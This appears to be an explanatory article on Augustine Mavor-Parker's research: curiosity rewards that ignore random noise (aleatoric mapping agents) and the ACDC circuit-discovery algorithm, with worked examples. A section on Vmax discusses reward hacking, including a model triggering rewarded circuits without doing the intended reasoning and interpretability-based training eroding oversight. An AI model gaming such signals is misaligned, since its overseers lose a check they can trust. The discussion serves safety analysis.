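# Augustine Mavor-Parker's research on automated circuit discovery and curiosity in AI agents

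## Who Augustine Mavor-Parker is and the ideas behind the research

Augustine Mavor-Parker is a machine-learning researcher who did his doctoral work at University College London (UCL) and later co-founded Vmax, an AI company in San Francisco. The core of his published work is two conference papers, from 2022 and 2023, which are the only ones listed on his author page in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers.

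The 2022 paper is about artificial agents that explore by seeking out surprises. Researchers have known since 1991 that such agents get stuck beside sources of pure randomness, which never stop surprising them. Mavor-Parker and three co-authors proposed a remedy and found that two popular methods thought to resist the problem can also get stuck.

The 2023 paper introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that searches a language model for the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Until then, researchers had traced those parts largely by hand, running a long series of experiments for each behaviour, which made larger models and more complicated behaviours hard to study.

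### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

Mavor-Parker's doctoral research at UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence was in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Someone new to a town might look for good bread in a similar way, trying different streets and gradually learning which ones lead to a bakery.

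The field's standard formal model is the Markov decision process. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five ingredients:

- a set of states S (the corners where the newcomer might be standing);
- a set of actions A (the turns they can take);
- a reward function R (the bread);
- a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state and reward once the agent has acted;
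- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Learning means finding a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible, where the return from time t is

r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

A bakery across town is worth almost as much as one around the corner when γ is near 1, but almost nothing when γ is near 0.

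Learning is difficult when rewards are rare. If the town has a single bakery, nearly every walk ends with nothing, and the newcomer can't tell a promising wrong turn from a hopeless one. One solution is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself, to the extrinsic reward from the environment. In the most common version, the agent has a second network that predicts what it will observe next, and the size of the prediction error becomes the intrinsic reward. An unfamiliar street is hard to predict, so the intrinsic reward for exploring it is high. As the agent learns the street, that reward shrinks, and it does better to move on. A weighting factor sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one.

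Now suppose that one shop window on the route contains a television tuned to static. The newcomer can't learn to predict the next frame, so the prediction error stays high and the newcomer never stops watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It arises because prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing the street plan, comes from lack of experience, so learning can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as not knowing the next frame of static, remains however much experience the newcomer gains. A useful curiosity reward would depend only on epistemic uncertainty.

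Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) tried to build such a reward in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. Their aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) predict how noisy the next observation will be and subtract the predicted noise from the curiosity reward. The researchers focused mainly on noise that the agent can trigger by its own actions, because several earlier remedies fail in that case.

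The idea came partly from neuroscience. In the early 2000s, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan had proposed that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals how unreliable the brain expects its own predictions to be. The abstract of the first preprint, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), introduced the agents as a form of curiosity modelled on the brain's acetylcholine system. When the work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, the abstract no longer mentioned the brain and reported the failures of rival methods instead. The discussion and appendices still covered the biology and proposed an experiment on rodents in virtual reality that could show which kind of uncertainty acetylcholine tracks.

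### Redwood Research and circuits

In early 2023 Mavor-Parker took part in REMIX, a research programme run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The programme focused on mechanistic interpretability, which examines the inside of a trained neural network to work out what procedure it follows. This was a considerable change from curiosity research, in which researchers design an agent's reward and watch what it does.

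These models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a running list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers with two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between words, so earlier words can affect how the model processes later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each word separately. Every part adds its output to the running list without erasing what was there, so a part near the end of the stack can directly use the output of one near the beginning.

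Because of this, a drawing of the model needs a great many lines. In the computational graph, each head or MLP layer is a node, and each connection that carries information from one part to another is an edge. A circuit is the small part of this graph that carries out one particular behaviour. It is like the few cables in a house's wiring plan that join the fuse box, the switch and the hall lamp, which are all someone needs to see to understand why the lamp lights up. An electrician planned the house's wiring, but a transformer's connections took on their roles during training, and nobody labelled them.

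*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with an earlier study by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model completes the year with a two-digit number greater than 17. They traced this behaviour to attention heads and other early parts that pick out the "17", and to late MLP layers that raise the probability of larger numbers. They found these parts through a series of experiments in which they replaced values inside the model and checked whether the answer changed.

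ACDC automates that chain by removing edges one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output. For the war sentences, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which human researchers had already identified. The researcher still has to choose the sentences, the measure of success and how finely to divide the model, and then explain what each recovered part does.

The paper appeared as a spotlight at NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It has five authors and no breakdown of who did what. The asterisks beside four of the names, including Mavor-Parker's, indicate work done partly at Redwood, not equal contribution. The acknowledgements credit other people with an early tool and a prototype from REMIX, and Arthur Conmy, the first author, separately thanks three researchers for conversations that shaped ACDC. On this evidence, Mavor-Parker is a co-author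 of the method, but no particular part of it can be attributed to him.

### Published views on risk

Mavor-Parker has said very little publicly about AI safety in his own name. A web search turns up no interview or talk in which he sets out a position. The only statements are two short, jointly written ones at the back of the papers. He is the only person who signed both, but that does not show that he drafted either.

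In the curiosity paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe their work as very far from deployment and name some ways it could go wrong. A curious agent may behave erratically in unfamiliar surroundings, which would be dangerous in a robot. In a recommender system, which decides what a user sees next, the agent might be intrinsically rewarded for behaviour its designers never intended. They give the noisy TV as an example of this problem. They add that estimating uncertainty does not ensure that an agent can identify the limits of its own predictions, and they warn against overconfidence about this. These are practical engineering cautions about one class of agent, not views on advanced AI in general.

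In the broader ACDC statement, Conmy and colleagues expect better interpretability to help researchers predict new properties of models, understand how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and find and fix errors. They also consider that its biggest effect might instead be more capable AI systems or new opportunities for misuse. A technique that lets developers steer a model away from biased output could also help someone steer it towards harmful output. They write that the benefits of transparency "appear to us to outweigh" the possible harms, since several proposed approaches to building AI safely include transparency.

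The five authors support that judgement by citing other safety researchers, but they don't estimate how large the harms might be. They are stating their position more than trying to persuade sceptics. They are firmer about the tool itself, which they say is not yet mature enough for uses where society depends on knowing exactly what a model will do.

### Return to reinforcement learning, and Vmax

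After ACDC, Mavor-Parker published again on reinforcement learning. He is the first author of the 2024 paper quoted above for its definitions, and Matthew Sargent, also of UCL, is the second. Mavor-Parker did part of the work while visiting OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford.

The paper addresses a disagreement about value functions, the networks that estimate how much future reward an action will bring. Each artificial neuron in such a network passes its input through a simple formula, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU). Two earlier groups used a sine wave instead and found that agents learned from fewer attempts, but the groups gave contradictory reasons. One said the waves become fast, which lets the network fit fine detail, while the other said they stay slow, which smooths over noise in the training signal.

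Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured a neuron's wave frequency by dividing the range of its inputs over a dataset by 2π, which gives the number of full waves the neuron passes through. They tracked this frequency as the networks trained on simulated walking and running robots. Both designs ended at similar, high frequencies wherever they had started, which favours the first explanation. The sine-wave networks learned faster, but they coped worse than ReLU networks when the researchers added noise to the agent's observations. Weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths, recovered some of the lost performance.

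Sargent and Mavor-Parker later founded Vmax together, according to a third-party directory entry titled *Vmax*, which also lists Mavor-Parker's reinforcement-learning PhD at UCL and AI safety work at Redwood. The company is in the portfolio of South Park Commons, a community and fund for people starting technology companies. South Park Commons' *Vmax* dates the company to 2025 and describes it as turning a customer's data and tests into environments where AI agents can train, and as building systems for "open-ended learning", in which agents set and pursue their own goals.

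Vmax now describes more ambitious aims than it once did. An older job advertisement for researchers in open-ended learning, Vmax's *Member of Technical Staff*, describes a laboratory whose research feeds a product for building training environments. In a more recent advertisement with the same title, for interpretability researchers, the company says it is building systems "to exceed humans in all capacities". It reasons that a model that learns from human experts tends to level off near their standard, so going further requires another source of learning. Mavor-Parker has not published a personal defence of the company's programme.

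The other source that Vmax has in mind combines his work on curiosity and circuit discovery. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training. The reward often comes from a verifier, such as a program that checks whether the answer to a sum is right. But people have to write verifiers, and many worthwhile tasks have no simple check. Vmax proposes to supplement or replace verifiers with intrinsic rewards, an idea from the curiosity work. Circuit discovery offers a new basis for these rewards, which would be computed from the model's internals, including its circuits. As a hypothetical example, if researchers found the circuit that a model uses when it works through a sum rather than recalling a familiar answer, they could reward the model whenever that circuit is active, even on problems whose answers nobody has checked.

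In a companion advertisement for algorithm researchers, Vmax says it wants to revive older ideas from reinforcement learning because it thinks current methods for training language models waste experience. These ideas include value functions of the kind studied in the 2024 paper.

The plan inherits a problem from both lines of work. An agent under training will exploit any gap between what its designers measure and what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. The noisy TV is a simple example, in which surprise is used as a proxy for discovery. A circuit is also a proxy, and usually an incomplete one, so a model might learn to activate the right parts without doing the right reasoning. Training on circuits would also weaken oversight, because interpretability can serve as an independent check on a model only as long as training does not push the model to satisfy the check. Finally,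 the plan would use interpretability to make AI systems more capable, which the ACDC paper lists as a possible harm.

Vmax is aware of at least part of this. The company wants staff to measure how well its rewards match intended behaviour and resist hacking. Its *Research Fellowship*, a three-to-six-month post for doctoral students, includes studying spurious features and internal signals that accompany a behaviour without causing it. Fellows are also expected to test whether rewards derived from interpretability improve learning, and to compare them with verifiers and standard curiosity methods. Vmax does not appear to have published any results from these comparisons.

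## How to build a curiosity reward that ignores random noise

An agent whose intrinsic reward is its prediction error has no reason to leave a noisy TV. Suppose one pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random on every frame. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every frame, however long the agent watches. A new corridor may be harder to predict at first, but once the agent has learned to predict it, the pixel yields more reward.

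The problem is worse when the agent's own actions can switch the noise on. An agent has to find a noisy TV that sits in one room, but if it carries the remote control, it can collect the reward anywhere. Mavor-Parker and colleagues expect a similar problem outside games, where a curious warehouse robot might keep watching another robot whose goal it doesn't understand.

A better reward has to separate epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner

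expected surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what it then observed. Information gain is how much the learner finds out about the environment's rules from the observation, and it falls to zero once the learner knows them. The entropy term is the randomness that remains even when the learner knows the rules perfectly, and it never falls. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent learns nothing but keeps a random display running because it earns reward for randomness it already knows about.

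### Why earlier remedies fail

Inverse-dynamics feature (IDF) curiosity trains a network to infer the agent's action from two successive observations. It then measures prediction error only on the features that this network uses. This excludes leaves blowing outside a window, since they reveal nothing about the agent's action. It can still include noise from a TV that the agent has just switched on, because the TV reveals the action.

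Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and does not predict the future. The copying error is large for unfamiliar observations, so it stays large if the TV never shows the same picture twice.

Ensemble disagreement trains several networks to predict the next observation and uses the variance between their predictions as the reward. On pure noise, the networks should all learn to predict the same average, at which point the reward disappears. This method targets epistemic uncertainty directly, but it requires training several networks instead of one.

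Counting visits to each state is simpler than any of these and works despite noise in small gridworlds, but it becomes impractical when there are too many states to count.

### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

An aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) uses a single prediction network with two output heads. At each step:

1. The network takes the current observation and the agent's action. For every element of the next observation, such as each pixel, one head predicts a mean μ and the other a variance σ².
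2. The next observation s arrives, and the agent computes its intrinsic reward, ‖s − μ‖² − η·Σσ². This is the squared error summed over all elements, minus η times the summed variance.
3. The network trains on the same observation. For each element, its loss is (s − μ)²/σ² + λ·log σ².
4. A separate policy network learns to choose actions that bring more reward.

The loss comes from Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's 2017 work on computer vision, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues added the factor λ. Dividing by the variance makes an error add less to the loss if the network predicted high variance. The logarithm increases the loss as the predicted variance rises, so predicting high variance lowers the total loss only where errors stay large.

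If the mean squared error on some element is e², the loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to σ², −e²/σ⁴ + λ/σ², equals zero. This gives σ² = e²/λ. Putting this into the reward gives an average reward on pure noise of e²(1 − η/λ).

With η and λ both set to 1, the network learns a variance of 0.25 for the random pixel, and the reward for watching it averages zero. In a new corridor, the network has not yet learned to predict errors, so its predicted variance should be low and most of the prediction error remains as reward.

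### Choosing λ

In practice, λ = 1 was a poor choice in Minigrid, a set of simple gridworlds made of rooms and doors. The table shows the calculation, with η = 1, alongside the number of new states the agents visited.

| λ | Variance that minimises the loss | Average reward on pure noise | New states, no TV | New states, with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10e² | −9e² | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | e² | 0 | 85 | 5 |
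| 10 | 0.1e² | 0.9e² | 44 | 3 |

The failure at λ = 10 follows from the formula, because the agent keeps nine-tenths of the reward for noise. At λ = 1 the agent should get no reward for noise, yet the TV still trapped it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to Minigrid's sparse observations, which in their experience kept the predicted variances too low.

Clipping is probably a second cause, though the paper does not discuss it. In Minigrid, the researchers clipped the intrinsic reward at zero to compensate for variance estimates that were too high. Suppose the squared error on noise is 6 half the time and 2 the other half. Subtracting the correct variance of 4 leaves +2 and −2, which average to zero. Clipping turns the −2 into 0, so the TV gives an average reward of 1. At λ = 0.1, the agent subtracts 40 instead of 4, so the clipped reward is 0 in both cases.

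The counts in the table come from an early version of the code, which recorded the new states found by only one of 16 parallel copies of the agent. They are therefore more useful as evidence that λ matters than as estimates of how many states an AMA can reach.

The *Super Mario* experiments used λ = 1 and η = 2, without clipping, so the formula penalizes noise with a reward of −e². The furthest distance was 616 without a TV and 715 with one. Raising λ to 10 weakens the subtraction, so noise earns a reward of 0.8e². The furthest distance then rose to 1,092 without the TV but fell to 451 with it. An engineer has to set λ in advance, and the researchers suggest estimating it from experience as future work.

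### The experiments

The first test had no agent. A network was given pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much larger for the random pairs. The AMA reward ended up equal for both kinds of pair in three runs with different random seeds.

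In Minigrid, the agent explored four or six rooms, and its "done" action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The researchers ran each method five times and tuned each competing method separately. Without the noise, AMAs and ordinary prediction-error agents both visited more states than an agent with no intrinsic reward. With the noise, the ordinary agents and RND did badly, while AMAs and the ensembles explored almost as well as before. Minigrid is therefore weak evidence for preferring AMAs to ensembles.

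The evidence against ensembles comes from *Super Mario* and *Space Invaders*, where the researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Agents learned from intrinsic reward alone, again in five runs per method, and the researchers measured exploration by game score (in *Mario*, by distance covered). With the photographs available, AMAs outperformed ordinary prediction error, IDF, RND and the ensembles. The researchers suspect that the other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly when a trap contains very many different images. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels in *Mario*, the ensembles did considerably worse still, and only AMAs avoided a collapse in performance.

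When the games had no TV, RND and IDF both beat AMAs, as they usually beat methods that predict raw pixels. The other methods ran with the default settings of their official code, whereas the researchers tuned AMAs' λ and η by trying configurations in Minigrid and then in the games, so the comparison somewhat favours AMAs.

These traps were all artificial, but the researchers also found a natural one in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze. Whenever the car leaves through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in random places. An IDF agent learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict either. In the 2021 preprint, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noted that this behaviour raised the game score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. They therefore measured how much of the maze the car covered.

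Adding the AMA subtraction to IDF kept the agent out of the trap. The pixel-based AMA agent found a different strategy. It robbed no banks, so the police never chased it and it could drive around freely. Its coverage was extremely good in two of five runs and good in two more, but in the remaining run the car stopped exploring. Most of the other rival methods also avoided the trap but didn't explore particularly well.

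### What the subtraction can get wrong

The loss does not distinguish large errors caused by random noise from large errors caused by incomplete learning. If part of the environment is predictable but hard to learn, the predicted variance can rise to cover the errors there, removing the reward for investigating further. Because the loss divides each error by the variance, those errors also count for less in training. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean separation of the two kinds of uncertainty.

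They also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike those in the training data. This is a problem for a curious agent, which is meant to seek out such observations, because an estimate that is too high would make it ignore something new. The researchers think that some randomness in the agent's choice of actions helps offset misleading rewards, as does clipping in Minigrid.

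### A prediction about acetylcholine

The researchers also applied this distinction to the brain. Yu and Dayan had left open which kind of uncertainty the chemical messenger acetylcholine signals. Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose that it signals expected aleatoric uncertainty, which would let an animal divert its attention from things it cannot learn to predict. They suggest that another messenger, norepinephrine, tracks epistemic uncertainty.

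The researchers proposed a test that puts a rodent in a virtual corridor with two reward zones. Responding in one zone always teleports the animal to the same spot, while responding in the other sends it somewhere random. If acetylcholine tracks epistemic uncertainty, it should decline in both zones as the animal learns how they work. If it tracks aleatoric uncertainty, it should decline in the predictable zone and stay high in the random one. They simulated both outcomes with a simple learning program but did not run the experiment on animals.

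### Later methods

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) took almost the opposite approach. The agent looks back at each outcome, learns a summary of the unpredictable part, and gives this summary to the predictor as an extra input. Any remaining error should concern the predictable part. The method improved exploration in Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. This randomness occurs whatever the agent does, so it does not test whether an agent will get stuck on a source of noise that it can switch on itself.

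In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), a second network estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is that estimate minus the current error (both as logarithms). Training does not improve predictions of random noise, so noise earns no reward on average. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Using a second network makes the measurement steadier than comparing two individual errors.

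Hou and colleagues used AMA as a baseline, and it did poorly. On the MNIST pairs, the LPM reward fell to zero for both random and predictable transitions after about 150 training steps. The AMA reward took about 400 steps, and until then it was higher for the random transitions. In *MountainCar*, a simulation of a car in a valley, they added an action that froze the car and returned random observations. With this noise, AMA's coverage of the possible positions and speeds dropped from 33.0% to 13.2%, LPM's from 76.5% to 67.0%, and an ensemble's from 91.2% to 61.0%.

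*Beyond Noisy-TVs* later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Its appendix lists settings for LPM but no values of λ or η for AMA, and the Minigrid table above shows how much those values can matter. Poor tuning might explain part of AMA's drop under noise, but it less obviously explains AMA's 33% coverage without noise, the lowest of the seven methods.

Learning progress takes a lot of computation to measure if the agent must retrain its model after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model that adapts to its input without retraining, as large language models do, could be used to measure it instead. They proved that no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their best candidate compares the model's predictions of the rest of an episode when one observation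 is hidden and when it is visible. Pure static gets no reward because hiding it doesn't change any later prediction. Some bias remains, because an observation that shows the agent where it is helps predict where it will be next, even if the agent already knows the whole map.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) proposes the method most similar to AMA among those from 2026. Like AMA, it subtracts a learned estimate of noise from the prediction error, but the estimate comes from a separate network, the critic, which learns how much error remains after each training update. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell on one side showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells on the other side showed a new random pattern at every visit.

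After 35,000 steps, the average error on the learnable side was 1.86 with the critic, 2.35 with random wandering and 7.11 with ordinary prediction error. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give 7.07, so the agent using ordinary prediction error had learned essentially nothing useful. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their noise estimate also includes errors that the network is too limited to reduce. They consider this an advantage because the agent then spends its time on what it can learn. They did not test AMA or ensembles, and have not yet tried the method outside the grid.

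Ensembles have also held up better in recent work than the 2022 games suggested. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) uses five networks and discounts any disagreement that earlier steps of a planned route would already resolve. In its noisy Minigrid tasks, one of the agent's actions randomly recoloured the floor or an object. RND, IDF and a method that rewards visits to rarely seen states all dropped to almost no successes, while CIG and plain ensemble disagreement kept finding the goals. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) classes methods that reward rarely seen states separately from curiosity.

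Ensembles ignore such noise only once their networks have converged on the same average, although Joseph and colleagues argue that they are immune by construction because disagreement vanishes when the outcome is truly random. In a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could recolour the walls, their plain ensemble explored less with the noise than without it, while CIG explored only slightly less. Random colours may also be easier to average out than the thousands of photographs in the 2022 games. Joseph and colleagues cite the AMA paper but did not test AMA, so their results do not show which method would do better under the same conditions.

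## How ACDC finds a circuit, step by step

Researchers who traced circuits by hand had all followed much the same routine, which Conmy and colleagues describe as three steps. ACDC automates only the third step, the experiments inside the model, so its results depend heavily on the researcher's choices in the first two.

### Step 1: prompts and a metric

The Greater-Than task illustrates the first step. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) generated sentences from a template, using 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as wars and pilgrimages. They left out years that GPT-2 Small processes as a single unit, such as 1700, because the model would never naturally produce such a year in two halves.

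Their metric, the probability difference, is the total probability of the valid end years minus the total probability of the invalid ones. For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", that is

(p₁₈ + p₁₉ + … + p₉₉) − (p₀₀ + p₀₁ + … + p₁₇)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts.

Each prompt also needs a corrupted prompt, a similar sentence without the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which here gives "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". Almost any ending is now valid, so the start year no longer rules out the numbers from 02 to 17. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so if part of the model produces a different value, the start year must be the cause.

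Patching in corrupted values cannot reveal a part that produces the same value for both prompts. Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem with tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. Some parts depended only on an item's position in a list, and the positions were the same in the original and corrupted lists. ACDC missed those parts until the researchers randomised the position information too.

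### Step 2: how finely to divide the model

The simplest graph treats each attention head and each MLP layer as one node, which gives GPT-2 Small about 11,600 edges. A finer graph splits each head's input into a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which words the head copies information from, and the value determines what it copies. This graph has 32,923 edges, but it shows whether an edge affects where a head gets its information or what the head passes on.

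A researcher can go further and give every neuron its own node, as Conmy and colleagues did with the Tracr models, or give every part a separate node at each word. Separate nodes for each word are useful when a part does different things at different words. Earlier researchers had found such a head in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions (the "docstring" task). ACDC could not show this because Conmy and colleagues gave the head a single node for the whole prompt. The prompts were long, and dividing them by word would have made the experiments much slower.

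### Step 3: patching one edge at a time

Hanna and colleagues' experiments with replaced values are an example of activation patching. To test the edge from MLP 10 to the output, a researcher runs the model on the 1517 sentence but gives the output node the value that MLP 10 produced for the 1501 sentence. MLP 11 still receives MLP 10's value for the 1517 sentence, so any change in the answer comes from the edge being tested.

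ACDC normally measures the change by KL divergence. If the full model G gives the next word w a probability G(w), and a reduced graph H gives it H(w), then

D_KL(G‖H) = Σ G(w) · log( G(w) / H(w) )

summed over all words and averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the value that every part produces.
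2. Let H be the full graph, and begin at the output node.
3. Take one edge that enters the current node, and let H_new be H without it. Run the original prompts again, putting the stored corrupted values on this edge and on every edge removed so far.
4. Remove the edge for good if D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise, put it back.
5. After testing every edge into the node, move one node back towards the input and repeat.

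For the war sentence, ACDC first tests the edges into the output. The edges from the late MLP layers matter, because replacing their values with those from the 1501 sentence makes answers such as "05" more likely. ACDC then tests the edges into those layers, which leads back to attention heads that carry the "17". If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, it can't affect the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too. Hanna and colleagues had also worked backwards from the output, but they chose each experiment themselves.

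The run that kept 68 edges used 100 prompts and a τ of 0.01585. It measured the probability difference instead of KL divergence, so ACDC removed an edge if doing so lowered that difference by less than τ. The paper's appendix prints the general removal condition with its two terms swapped, so using it as printed with another metric would remove the edges that matter most.

### Why ACDC misses backup parts

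A tiny example shows both how the algorithm runs and where it fails. Suppose two heads produce values x and y, and an MLP layer combines them as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, this formula is an OR gate: the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. On the prompt under study both inputs are 1, and the researcher patches with zeros.

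- With both edges in place, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
- ACDC sets x to 0. The output is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so nothing has changed and ACDC removes x.
- ACDC sets y to 0 while x is still 0. The output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps y.

The resulting circuit contains only y. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but disabling y in the full model would not stop the behaviour, because x would still produce the same output. If ACDC had tested y first, it would have kept x instead.

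Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose also testing in the opposite direction, starting with the corrupted prompt, where both inputs are 0, and restoring one original value at a time. Restoring either x or y raises the output to 1, so this test finds both. However, it can miss parts of an AND gate, which needs both inputs, because restoring one alone changes nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two tests. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, so the parts that ACDC misses may be backups that a model uses when another path fails.

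### Choosing what to measure

The choice between KL divergence and a task metric matters most for parts of the model that push it away from the right answer. Suppose valid and invalid end years are the only two outcomes, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The table shows what might happen when ACDC tests two edges separately.

| | Probability of a valid year | Probability difference | KL divergence from the full model |
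|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Without edge A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Without edge B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Edge A helps the model answer correctly, and a search using either metric would keep it at a low threshold. Edge B makes the model less confident in the right answer. Removing B improves the probability difference, so a search using that metric would discard it. But removing B changes the model's behaviour more than removing A does, as measured by KL divergence.

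Earlier researchers found parts like edge B in GPT-2 Small's handling of the indirect-object task. In this task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that Mary gave someone a bottle of milk, and it should name John as the recipient. The parts they found are "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. When ACDC used this metric, it did not recover the negative heads at any threshold.

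The logit difference can also overshoot. During one run of a modified early version of ACDC, it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the circuit researchers had found by hand scored 3.55. Conmy and colleagues tried removing edges according to how closely the result matched the full model's score, but this was unstable. When the reduced graph scores too high, removing a useful part brings its score closer to the full model's, so ACDC discards a part it would have kept if the score had been too low.

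KL divergence avoids this problem, and the researcher does not have to specify right and wrong answers. But it compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so ACDC can keep an edge because it affects words unrelated to the task. Conmy and colleagues found KL divergence the most reliable metric overall, though less effective on the docstring task.

### Replacement values and the order of tests

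Zeros are simpler than corrupted values because they need no second set of prompts. They can also expose parts that corrupted prompts miss. ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly when it used zeros. In an ordinary language model, however, a part may never produce a zero, so using one gives the parts that receive it unfamiliar input, which may be enough to change the output.

On the docstring task, ACDC kept 98 edges when it used corrupted values and 177 when it used zeros at the same threshold. The larger circuit matched the full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 3.35 compared with 0.67. But on a task about repeated word sequences, zeros generally gave circuits closer to the full model. Conmy and colleagues could not fully explain this, but suggest that zeros may disrupt negative parts more.

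The order of the tests matters because ACDC runs each one with the earlier removals in place. By default, it tests the heads in a layer from the highest number to the lowest, although the numbers are only labels. For the repeated-sequence task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by starting from the lowest.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied the search order within each layer on the indirect-object task while keeping τ at 0.00398. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one. With zero ablation, the average rose to 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in every run. A circuit from a single run can therefore include edges that depend on the arbitrary search order. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that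 most runs select.

### Choosing the threshold

A high τ gives a small circuit that is easy to read but may leave out important parts. On the indirect-object task, τ = 0.0575 produced a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had earlier identified by hand. It included no negative heads. At τ = 0.00398, on the finer graph, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This circuit included negative heads and several heads that the earlier researchers had not reported. Those unreported heads might be real parts of the circuit that people had overlooked, or irrelevant ones that the low threshold let in.

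The docstring task shows the same trade-off on a graph of 1,377 edges. At τ = 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges with a KL divergence of 1.2 from the full model. At τ = 0.005, it kept 258 edges and the divergence fell to 0.33.

τ limits the damage from each removal, not the total. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family of open language models, Makou and colleagues used a τ of about 0.0006 and ended with a KL divergence of 0.50, nearly 800 times as large. ACDC had removed more than 97% of some 80,000 edges, and many small increases had added up. Researchers therefore need to measure the finished circuit and cannot rely on a low τ to guarantee a close match.

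No formula gives the right threshold. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001 for each model. They ruled out any threshold for which another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, then chose among the rest. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two or three, so the number of edges in a published circuit partly reflects the researcher's preference.

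### Running time

As Atkinson and Prakash (2024) point out in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, each test requires running the model again, so the search takes longer when there are more edges or each run is slower. On the coarse graph of GPT-2 Small, with 50 prompts, the search that found nine heads took 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Some larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. A low threshold probably lengthens the search because fewer nodes drop out early.

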